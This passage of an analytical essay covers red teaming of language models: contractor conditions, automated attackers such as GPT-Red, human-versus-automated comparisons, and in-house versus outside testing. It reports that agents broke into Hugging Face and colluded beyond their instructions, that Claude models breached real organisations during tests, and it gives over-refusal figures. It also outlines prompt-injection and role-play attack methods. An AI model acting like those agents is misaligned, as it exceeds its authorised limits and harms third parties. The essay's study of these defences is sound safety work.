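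The two sides disagree about whether the basic protections existed at all. Workers' messages, task instructions and records of who used counselling could help settle the question, but confidentiality agreements make it hard for anyone outside the case to check. The complaint covers people who reviewed images or wrote safe replies, so it can't show how much of the alleged harm came from attacking a model.

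### Surveillance and bonuses for speed

In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in four European countries. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports the allegation that up to 19 trackers monitored people as they worked, and that some recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The research collective DiPLab found that the resulting file could be used to replay a whole work session as a video. Workers also had to pass repeated identity and face checks.

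Scale AI rejected the complaints as unfounded. In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it disclosed its practices, obtained workers' consent, and uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately. It adds that only certain projects use the tool that records screen activity, and that workers turn it on themselves.

A laboratory has good reasons for some of these checks, since shared accounts and hidden chatbot use can spoil its data. But constant recording could add to the strain of red teaming, because a person pretending to be an abuser or a terrorist may worry about how the transcript would look to someone who didn't know about the assignment.

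Workers also told DiPLab that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for 12 of those hours would have 3.6 minutes per task. Kim and colleagues' participants averaged one documented attack every 11 minutes, a pace at which 200 attacks would take nearly 37 hours. The comparison is rough, because these participants were beginners and the bonuses were not specifically for red teaming, but a red-teamer working toward a similar bonus would have little time to develop a new attack.

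### How working conditions could affect the attacks

None of these studies measured whether pressure on red-teamers changes the attacks they submit, but the incentives suggest that it makes attacks more cautious and repetitive. A contractor who loses pay when a task runs over time has good reason to reuse a template that worked before. A contractor who fears removal after a poor rating has reason to avoid an unusual attack that a reviewer might not understand.

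People also repeat themselves without such pressure. Kim and colleagues' participants received full pay whatever they produced, yet one used role-play in five of eight attacks, changing the character from, for example, an interviewer to a blind date. So better conditions would not eliminate repetition. But most participants struggled until their first success and then improved quickly, which suggests a very short time limit could stop people just as they are becoming effective.

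One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a person's judgement. If this happens to red-teamers, they may gradually start to rate serious harm as mild. A laboratory could check for this by giving them similar test items at the start and end of a long project.

Letting workers skip whatever upsets them helps protect them, but the most disturbing conversations will then probably receive the fewest labels. The solution is to record which topics people avoid and find willing, well-supported contributors to label those conversations. Forcing people to continue could harm them and might produce careless labels.

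A laboratory could test the effect of time pressure by randomly giving some contractors a strict time limit and others none, while paying both groups the same hourly rate. Judges who don't know which group is which would then count the distinct weaknesses each group finds per paid hour.

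## How much of this work can models do instead?

Red-teamers write attacks, judge the answers, and notice kinds of harm that nobody had listed. By 2026, models could do much of the writing and judging once people had defined what counts as a failure, and models need no breaks, counselling or hourly wage. There is far less evidence that they can notice unlisted harms, so laboratories still have a reason to expose people to the work.

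### Models that attack other models

Red teaming by language models largely began with *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which DeepMind had one model write questions for a chatbot. A classifier that could already recognise offensive text scored the chatbot's answers. Half a million questions drew about 18,000 offensive answers (3.7%). DeepMind also used model-written attacks in training its chatbot Sparrow.

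The classifier's scores can also serve as the reward for training the attacker by reinforcement learning. In one version, this raised the rate of offensive answers above 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker repeated an approach that worked, as did the Anthropic workers who reused a template.

One remedy is to reward variety as well as success:

reward = harmfulness of the answer + bonus for differing from other attacks

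Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, tested such a bonus in attacks on GPT-2, an early language model. With the bonus, a classifier judged 31% of GPT-2's outputs toxic, compared with less than 1% without an attack. Without the bonus, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced a toxic output.

OpenAI has since used automated attacks on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker, focused mainly on prompt injection, that trained against a group of defending models while they trained against it. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a failure, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and still completing its original task. A defender that refused everything would therefore have scored badly, which guards against the excessive refusals that Anthropic's early data produced. As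 the defenders improved, old tactics stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new ones. Redwood Research had wanted to put the same pressure on its contractors but updated its classifier too rarely to do so.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come from the user. This is weak evidence of general robustness, since the model was trained on attacks from the same source.

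### Expanding a few human prompts into many

A model can also start from attacks that people have written, an approach called seed expansion. OpenAI expanded red-teamers' prompts this way to build tests for DALL-E 3. Anthropic used the approach for training in 2022, when it added about 140,000 model-written prompts to some 42,000 that its red-teamers had written. As of 2026, OpenAI sometimes gives GPT-Red a person's attack and has it search for variations.

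Expansion is a good way to check a fix. If a laboratory has trained a model to resist one prompt, testing it on 200 rewordings will show whether the training fixed the weakness or only taught the model to recognise the original wording. Expansion also reduces the amount of unpleasant text that people have to write and read. Ahmad and colleagues expect automation to leave people more time for the work where they are most useful.

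When a model writes new prompts from human examples, the larger set still has the gaps in those examples. If 50 human prompts exploit only five weaknesses, the 10,000 that a model writes from them may exploit only the same five.

### Judging answers against written rules

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a two-stage method that keeps human-written attacks but replaces human judgements of harm with a model's.

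In the first stage, a chatbot trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts. It then criticised each answer against a written principle, such as avoiding help with crime, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, which gave it examples of good replies to harmful requests. Anthropic's earlier red-team data had lacked such examples.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a language model picks the one that better follows a principle. The probability it gives each answer becomes the label, so an uncertain choice might count as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. The researchers trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

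People still did the final judging. Crowd workers compared the finished models and judged the new ones less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. The researchers had told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which suited the new method and makes the results hard to compare with Anthropic's earlier ones.

OpenAI's version breaks the judgement into smaller pieces. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote simple statements about an answer, such as "it contains an apology" or "it judges the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

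total = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Suppose a user asks for help with a bank robbery. The rules subtract 6 points for helping with the crime and 2 for scolding the user, and the grading model assigns 100% probability to its judgment on each.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery plan | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Scolding refusal | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Polite refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

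Reinforcement learning now favours polite refusals over scolding ones because a single rule distinguishes them. If OpenAI changes its policy on refusals, staff can rewrite the rule without paying people to relabel the data.

Mu and colleagues compared training with rules to training on human safety labels. The model trained on human labels gave no unsafe answers in their main test, but it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The model trained with rules gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time and wrongly refused about 3% of acceptable requests. Training with rules balanced the two kinds of error better overall, but a laboratory worried about a catastrophic answer might prefer the model trained on human labels.

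Both methods reduce the number of labels people have to supply, but people still write the principles and check the judge against examples they have labelled themselves. Model judges fit best where, in Coyne's terms, annotators only extend the developers' judgement, because the developers can write down what they want. They are a poor substitute for annotators who supply evidence about opinion. For example, OpenAI can't find out whether Nigerians object to a picture of a cat's eye by having a model apply OpenAI's rules.

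### Harms that nobody has listed

Casper and colleagues argue that most automated red teaming assumes someone has already done the hardest step, which is working out what the failures look like. An attacker that learns from a classifier's scores will find only the failures the classifier can recognise. They add that if the classifier can do this efficiently, the developer could use it to filter the training data or the model's answers, and red teaming would add little.

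"Explore, Establish, Exploit" (Casper et al., 2023) proposes that people first read a varied sample of the model's outputs, then decide what counts as a failure and train a classifier on their labels. The automated attack begins only after that. The researchers tried this on GPT-3, looking for false statements. Contractors labelled 20,000 of the model's statements as true, false or neither by common knowledge. The researchers added "neither" after seeing how many outputs were opinions or too vague to classify.

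The control was a classifier trained on an existing dataset of true and false claims. The attacker that used it learned to produce toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably labelled false. The attacker that used the main classifier steered GPT-3 towards American politics and elicited statements on subjects that often attract misinformation.

The control shows how badly a ready-made classifier can mislead an attacker. The new classifier had more data, data from the target model itself and a third label, so the control doesn't show which change solved the problem. The human definition was also imprecise, since the two people labelling each statement agreed only 60.5% of the time.

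Training on prompt injection attacks is useful even though the laboratory can easily recognise when they succeed. In a test, the laboratory plants the malicious instruction, so it can check whether the agent obeyed. A deployed agent has no record of which emails are malicious, so the test's checker can't simply be used as a filter. The claim that a good classifier makes red teaming unnecessary therefore applies poorly to prompt injection.

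The claim that an automated attacker finds only what its judge can recognise has held up better. Each of GPT-Red's training environments defined what the attacker could control and what counted as success. Within those limits, GPT-Red found a class of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning notes. OpenAI's researchers said in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that they had not seen this class of attack before, but it was a new way to cause a known harm. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes an automated attacker for AI agents, similarly measures coverage against its own list of nine risks and twelve strategies. The attacker's first 500 successful attacks covered every risk and strategy on the list, but that measure could not reveal a risk outside it.

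Instructions written by people also influence what an automated attacker finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods, then ran 22,500 model-written attacks while changing only the instructions. Very broad and very specific descriptions of a risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples in the instructions was associated with more successes, while including definitions of harm was associated with fewer. These last two results come from comparing just five original templates, so other differences between the templates could explain them. No human attackers took part, and people might respond differently to the instructions. Still, the experiment is a reason to publish the instructions along with any success rate.

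Models can help extend a list of harms. In 2024, OpenAI had GPT-4 Turbo brainstorm examples of illicit advice for an attacker to pursue, and used rule-based rewards to check for each one. But a person had already chosen illicit advice as the category.

More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described new tests of whether agents with separate tasks seek each other out and act together beyond their instructions. The tests draw on what OpenAI observed when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions on a simulated message board in 52% of samples. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it could automate the search. Automated attackers might have exposed the behaviour without the incident, but in this case the tests came after the failure.

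### Direct comparisons of people and programs

Three comparisons of human and automated attackers from 2025 and 2026 give quite different impressions of which is better. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared an automated search with contest entrants on 29 shared scenarios. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform where people practise attacks on language models.

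| Comparison | What counts as one case | Automated success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scenario | 84% | 13% |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Scenario | 69% | 100% together, 75% for the best individual |
| Mulla and colleagues | One user's work on one challenge | 69.5% | 47.6% |

The gap between GPT-Red and the human participants in OpenAI's test is too large to dismiss, and GPT-Red had not trained on the test scenarios. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and its announcement doesn't give the number of people who took part or how many attempts they and GPT-Red made. If GPT-Red could try thousands of times and each person only a few, the result would be better evidence of the value of persistence than of skill per attempt.

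The comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second* is biased the other way, in favor of people. Their 100% success rate counts a scenario as a success if any entrant succeeded, whereas the automated search had only one run per scenario. If each of 100 entrants had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them. The search also used an ordinary model from 2025, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-Red specifically to attack, so improvement over time may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's result.

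In Mulla and colleagues' data, "automated" means that a person used a program for at least part of the work. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write such a program may already have been more skilled. The labels also partly reflected persistence, because the researchers counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so anyone who gave up quickly lowered the manual success rate. When manual attackers succeeded, they were sometimes much faster, particularly on challenges that needed a creative idea.

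All three comparisons also measure outcomes that a program can check, such as whether an agent sent an email or revealed a secret, so they provide little evidence about subtle stereotypes, bad medical advice or other failures that require judgement to recognise. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on when attack success rates are comparable, still describes manual red teaming as critical for finding new kinds of attack.

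The evidence on the variety of model-written attacks is mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best models trained to attack. But among the trained models, the more successful ones also produced more varied attacks. Both results concern how different the texts are, not how many weaknesses they exploit, and neither compares models with people.

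Automation's clearest advantage is the lower cost of each additional attack. *AutoRedClaw* reports a generation cost of at most $0.10 per successful attack, compared with $2.80 or more in prize money in the two agent contests. These figures come from different tasks and leave out the cost of building each system, which can be enormous. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) describes its model's training as the largest documented safety training run for a language model. If an automated attacker cost $1 million to develop and saved $2.70 per success, a laboratory would need about 370,000 successes to recover the money. A company that attacks every new model during training could reach that number, but a small developer probably could not.

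### Which jobs people still do

OpenAI has largely stopped relying on people for most of the prompt injection attacks it uses in training. In its announcement of GPT-Red, the company calls human red teaming a critical part of its safety work but says it can't produce the volume and diversity of data that training requires. Precursors of GPT-Red contributed to the training of each production model from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI also used a similar attacker on its web browser in 2025 (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

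Testing still uses both models and people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, models wrote the fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which makes the test harder to pass by memorization. Other models played distressed users in long conversations about mental health. OpenAI also tested Astra on difficult requests from human red-teamers and on cases based on real conversations with users. These conversations now provide some of the hard cases that a laboratory might once have paid crowd workers to invent.

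Attacks from external contests remain useful for checking automated results. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. On 1,810 selected attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios differ, and Gray Swan had selected the attacks, so the gap between 3% and 8.5% could come from a harder test. The gap is still a reason not to judge a model only by an attacker related to the one it trained against.

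People also cover formats that automated attackers handle badly. GPT-Red is still fairly weak at using images, and OpenAI says that people and GPT-Red each find some attacks the other misses. Governments also continue to support human contests. NIST, the American standards agency, describes them as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

*Constitutional AI* and the work on rule-based rewards show that a lab can replace most human labels of harm, but they don't show what share of a 2026 model's labels came from people. OpenAI didn't say in its GPT-Red announcement how many human-written attacks went into GPT-5.6's training, either directly or as seeds. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether contractors now write few attacks for training or still write many, from which models generate more.

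## When is an outside programme better than an in-house one?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all use both staff and outsiders to attack their models, so a laboratory mostly has to decide which jobs to give to each group. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The survey shows wide support for outside testing in principle, but not when outsiders would do better than staff.

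| | In-house team | Outside programme |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low, since the developer employs the testers | Higher only if someone else chooses and pays them |
| Range of knowledge | Deep on the model, narrow on languages and fields | Wide, if recruitment is varied |
| Speed | Quick to start, slow to produce large amounts | Slow to start, quick to produce large amounts |
| Cost | Salaries all year round | Payment by project, plus staff to manage it |
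| Depth of access | Training data, early versions and internal tools | Usually just a way to send prompts |
| Secrecy | Few people to trust | More people and more computer systems to trust |
| Chance of action | Close to the trainers, but under the same managers | Depends on having someone inside who will act |

### More people and wider coverage

A bigger crowd does not always find more kinds of attack. In 2022, Anthropic's staff found role-play attacks that were missing from the data of its 324 crowd workers. Ganguli and colleagues describe the staff's testing as informal, so it was probably a much smaller effort.

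A few staff can be more likely than a large crowd to find a tactic, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each crowd worker has a 0.1% chance of thinking of a certain tactic. The chance that at least one of 300 workers thinks of it is about 26%. If only 50 of them do enough work to get past the obvious ideas, the chance falls to about 5%. Five staff members who use the model every day, and who each have a 10% chance, have a 41% chance between them. Outsiders have the advantage when the attack is an insult that only Hausa speakers recognise. A single student in Kano might think of it within an hour, while five English-speaking engineers have almost no chance of doing so.

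Anthropic's experience is not a fair comparison of staff and crowd workers, because Ganguli and colleagues do not report how long the staff spent or which of the crowd's discoveries the staff would have missed. The crowd's working conditions may also matter more than their being outsiders. Feffer and colleagues found that crowd teams working under time limits tended to stay with risks that were easy to elicit, which could leave harder ones untested. Experts with more time explored different risks in more detail.

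Staff also have blind spots. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in that training, where the developers have already prepared defences. A tester who talks to the defenders every day may also stop thinking of attacks that the defenders haven't considered, though knowing a model well can help a tester notice a general weakness, such as its willingness to play any character.

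Outside experts, like in-house staff, can miss problems that ordinary users notice. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but they confused or annoyed people when a chatbot asked the questions, so the team shortened them.

### Speed, cost and access

In-house staff can start testing a new version on the day it is ready, while an outside programme first needs recruits, contracts and instructions. This delay matters for RLHF because comparisons are most useful when they come from the current model. If a laboratory updates its chat model every week, as Anthropic did for a time in 2022, and a vendor takes four weeks to deliver, the data comes from a model four versions old. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using internal teams early on to make the first observations and decide where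 outsiders should look.

Once an outside programme is running, it can produce far more data than an in-house one in the same time. Participants in the 2023 DEF CON challenge had 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. Five employees who each managed 40 conversations a day would need about 87 working days to match that.

Wages can be a small part of the cost of red-teaming. Crowd workers' pay was at most a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's project, so having staff make the same attacks at five times the labour cost would have raised the total by no more than about 40%. The costs of expert programmes are harder to compare because, as Feffer and colleagues found, developers usually disclosed what they spent on crowd workers but not on experts.

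Staff can also examine training data and compare early versions of a model, which helps them trace a failure to its cause. They can test a whole product as well as the model inside it, as Microsoft's in-house red team aims to do in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). OpenAI gives some outside experts model versions without safeguards, but most outsiders can only send prompts. This seriously limits their ability to investigate failures but matters much less for collecting training data, because a worker needs to see only two replies to produce a comparison.

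### What stops a finding from reaching the trainers

Outsiders' findings are useful only if someone inside acts on them. Ren and colleagues' interviews suggest several reasons this may not happen, the most basic of which is timing. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch.

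In one project, an outsourced red team found a way to pause the sensors behind an AI weather forecasting system and made the system produce fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought they could use the reports to promote the product on social media. When they realised how serious the flaw was, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw lay in the system's basic design, and its defenders could not fix it. Another outsourced tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of a test that the defenders should be allowed to win, because this would avoid trouble later.

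Both of these testers worked for outside firms, but that did not protect the tests from management pressure, because outside firms risk losing clients just as employees risk losing their jobs.

Other organisations limited what testers could find. One interviewee tested a government chatbot with a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, checking whether it would repeat them. At a social media company, four people each monitored part of a keyword list and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry for AI safety, because regulators would punish only the worst. A team with goals like these will miss most of the findings that could improve a model.

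Red-teamers tended to have little power. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

The study is small, covers one country and relies on interviewees' accounts of their own workplaces. More than half of them had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and many tested finished products rather than supplying training data. The study can't show how common these problems are at the laboratories that build the leading models. But the incentive behind them exists at any organisation with a launch date, because late findings are expensive.

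A laboratory may find it easier to use training data than to act on a written finding. It can add a batch of comparisons to the next round of RLHF without anyone admitting that a design was wrong, while a report of a deep flaw requires a manager to decide whether to delay the product. A laboratory that quickly uses new data may still ignore such reports.

Companies' published safety policies offer little reassurance about in-house programmes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria from established risk management. No company scored above 10% for committing to use red-team findings in its models of how harm might occur, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Anthropic also replaced its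 policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

### Is red teaming a display of care?

Critics have argued that some red teaming exists mainly to look responsible. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, Microsoft's on Bing Chat and the DEF CON event. The exercises often had a vague purpose, and developers had no common standard for what to report. Only half of the exercises resulted in published examples of specific harms. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them much.

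Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming back to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. They argue that red teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. A red team in their sense would also ask whether a product needed AI at all. They want an organisation to record every problem that testers find, decide how serious each one is, fix those that matter and check that the fixes caused no new problems. They call red teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise".

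Developers acknowledge some limits of red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues write that it "is not a panacea" and that its findings can go out of date as a model changes. They add that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks that testers discover. Microsoft's team acknowledges healthy scepticism about whether current red teaming works, and responds with lessons and case studies from over 100 products. Red teaming has also led to improvements at OpenAI, such as stronger defences after testers got past DALL-E's filters.

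These examples show that some findings lead to changes. But the developers chose which examples to publish, so outsiders can't tell what share of serious findings led to changes. Among the critics, Feffer and colleagues relied on public information about six exercises and accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, so their study can show poor disclosure but not neglect. The charge that red teaming is for show is more convincing when a company says only that experts tested a model than when someone measures the effect of the work, as Redwood Research did with its injury classifier.

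### When the developer picks, pays and binds the tester

Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one benefit of external red teaming, because it can reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. But the developer usually decides who tests the model, how much to pay them and what they may reveal. A tester who wants another contract has a reason to be gentle, and one who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't object if the developer describes the results too favourably.

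The choice of tester can distort the results even if nobody lies. Suppose five firms each try 100 prompts on a model that fails on 10% of such prompts. By chance, the lowest failure rate among the five will average between 6% and 7%. A developer that publishes only that result makes the model look safer than it is. Announcing every test before it begins would prevent this.

The conflict of interest is weaker when a laboratory buys training data, because the laboratory wants failures to train on and a vendor that sends easy attacks is not delivering what was ordered. The conflict is much stronger when a finding could delay a release, or when the company plans to present the result to the public as evidence of safety. A laboratory can therefore reasonably choose and pay the people who supply its comparisons, but it should not choose everyone who vouches for the finished model.

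A data vendor is badly placed to vouch for a developer. Mercor, one such vendor, got about 91% of its revenue from AI model developers in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. A company that depends this much on a few developers would risk a great deal by publicly criticising one of them.

Testers would be more independent if a regulator, or a fund that several developers paid into, chose them, paid them a fixed fee and let them publish their findings once the developer had had time to fix the problem. A rule that only requires outside audits would do less. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer could meet such a commitment with auditors who lack expertise or independence. They also describe a Californian law that allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its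 own safety policy. But many policies say only that the company "may consider" an action, so they contain few commitments it could break, and it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

A legal safe harbour would help researchers whom no developer has hired. The developer would promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they test its models in good faith and follow published rules. Researchers could study subjects the company had not listed and publish results it disliked. Participants in Anthropic's bounty, by contrast, need the company's permission to publish a jailbreak. The rules would have to require researchers to notify the developer privately before publishing and forbid tests on other people's accounts or data, because otherwise criminals could claim the same protection.

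Neither change would do much for RLHF directly, because independent researchers would mostly produce findings about released models, and the developer would still decide whether to turn those findings into training data. The benefit would be that the public could find out when the developer had not used them.

### What can leak

Every outsider with access to an unreleased model is another person who could leak confidential information about it. Even the instructions can be sensitive, because they may describe new features and show which failures worry the developer most.

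Publishing red-team transcripts can also do harm. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse, and recommend strict access rules and responsible disclosure. Confidentiality therefore serves safety, especially in hazardous fields, though it also protects developers from embarrassment. A time limit on confidentiality would help to separate these two purposes, because a developer has a good reason to hide a jailbreak that still works but a much weaker one to hide how many jailbreaks it received last year.

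Outside testers may also gain a commercial advantage. If a tester discovers in March that a model due for release in May can review contracts, they have two months to prepare a product before competitors know. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners" and say it needs addressing, but offer no remedy. A laboratory could ask testers to declare their business interests, give them access for shorter periods and use a different group for each model.

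Vendors concentrate these risks because one company can hold data from many projects. Mercor told TechCrunch that it was among the companies affected by a March 2026 attack through LiteLLM, an open-source software project, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. TechCrunch reviewed a sample of the allegedly stolen data, which included material referring to Slack messages, as well as videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes, but that it is unclear how much labelled data or how many of the laboratories' methods were exposed. Meta paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by July.

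Mercor works for competing laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Contractors have accused it in court of training clients' models on material that might belong to other companies, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Mercor calls the claims in these lawsuits speculative.

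The number of competing clients may grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say Mercor hopes to win more clients in Asia, including Chinese model developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories already spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though that figure covers much more than red teaming.

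Sharing a vendor has some safety benefit, because a contractor who finds a new attack on one laboratory's model can try it on another's, and both can then fix the weakness. But the contractor might also bring the first laboratory's instructions to the second, which is neither necessary for safety nor required by the contract. A laboratory can reduce the risk of leaks by having contractors work on the laboratory's computers, so that the vendor holds their names and hours but not their transcripts. A thief could then take less from the vendor, though a contractor could still photograph the screen.

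### Test accidents and pledges in 2026

Outside testing can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Irregular, an outside firm, ran only some of the tests, so the accidents are not evidence that outside firms are more careless than staff. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from July and has since lifted the halt. The accidents show that a contract for testing AI agents has to specify who checks that the test environment is sealed off from the internet.

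In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who assess models from within the developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could have nearly as much access as staff, but their independence would still depend on who chose them, who paid them and whether they could publish without permission.

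The accidents and the pledges are about evaluating models, not supplying training data. An embedded evaluator might discover that a model helps with cyberattacks, but would not normally produce the thousands of comparisons needed to train the model not to help.

### A worked choice

Suppose a laboratory has to reduce hate speech in ten languages and stop its model from helping with dangerous virology work. Its small in-house red team works in English. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the two jobs differ.

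For hate speech, the laboratory should recruit outside teams where each language is spoken. In each language, 20 attackers produce 2,000 conversations in total. A quarter of these are harmless requests on the same subjects, such as a question about what a slur means, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever the topic comes up. The judges come from the groups that the hate speech targets. Two judges compare two replies from each conversation and record whether each reply breaks a written rule. A third decides the quarter of cases in which the first two disagree.

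If a conversation takes 11 minutes and each judgement takes 3, each language needs about 367 hours of attacks and 225 hours of judging. Training, breaks and support add a third, which brings the total for ten languages to about 7,900 hours.

For virology, one in-house scientist leads four outside specialists whom the laboratory vetted itself. They work only on the laboratory's computers, and no data vendor is involved. They first test a version of the model without safeguards to learn what it knows. They then produce 300 carefully explained comparisons from a later version, spending two hours on each.

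| | Hate speech | Virology |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20,000 conversations | 300 comparisons |
| Paid hours | 7,900 | 600 |
| Assumed hourly cost | $25 | $150 |
| Total | About $197,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost per item | About $10 | $300 |

Outsiders are the better choice for the hate speech work because the laboratory needs variety and a leaked insult would do limited damage. Two full-time employees per language could finish the work in about ten weeks, but they would decide what counts as hate speech for everyone who speaks the language, and the attacks would reflect their habits. The case for outsiders is weaker in virology, where a leak could do far more damage and a few good judges are more useful than a crowd.

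In each language, the laboratory should keep all the conversations from four of the 20 attackers out of training and use them as a test. Dividing the data by attacker makes it harder for the model to pass by recognising one person's style. For virology, the laboratory should ask an independent body to test the finished model with questions it has not shown the laboratory, and to report to the board rather than the product manager.

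The head of training should answer every serious finding in writing within ten working days, and the release should wait until someone has retested the fix. If the laboratory can't spare staff for this, it should order fewer attacks. If it doesn't employ a virologist, it should hire one before it brings in the specialists, because otherwise nobody on staff could tell whether the specialists' findings were right.
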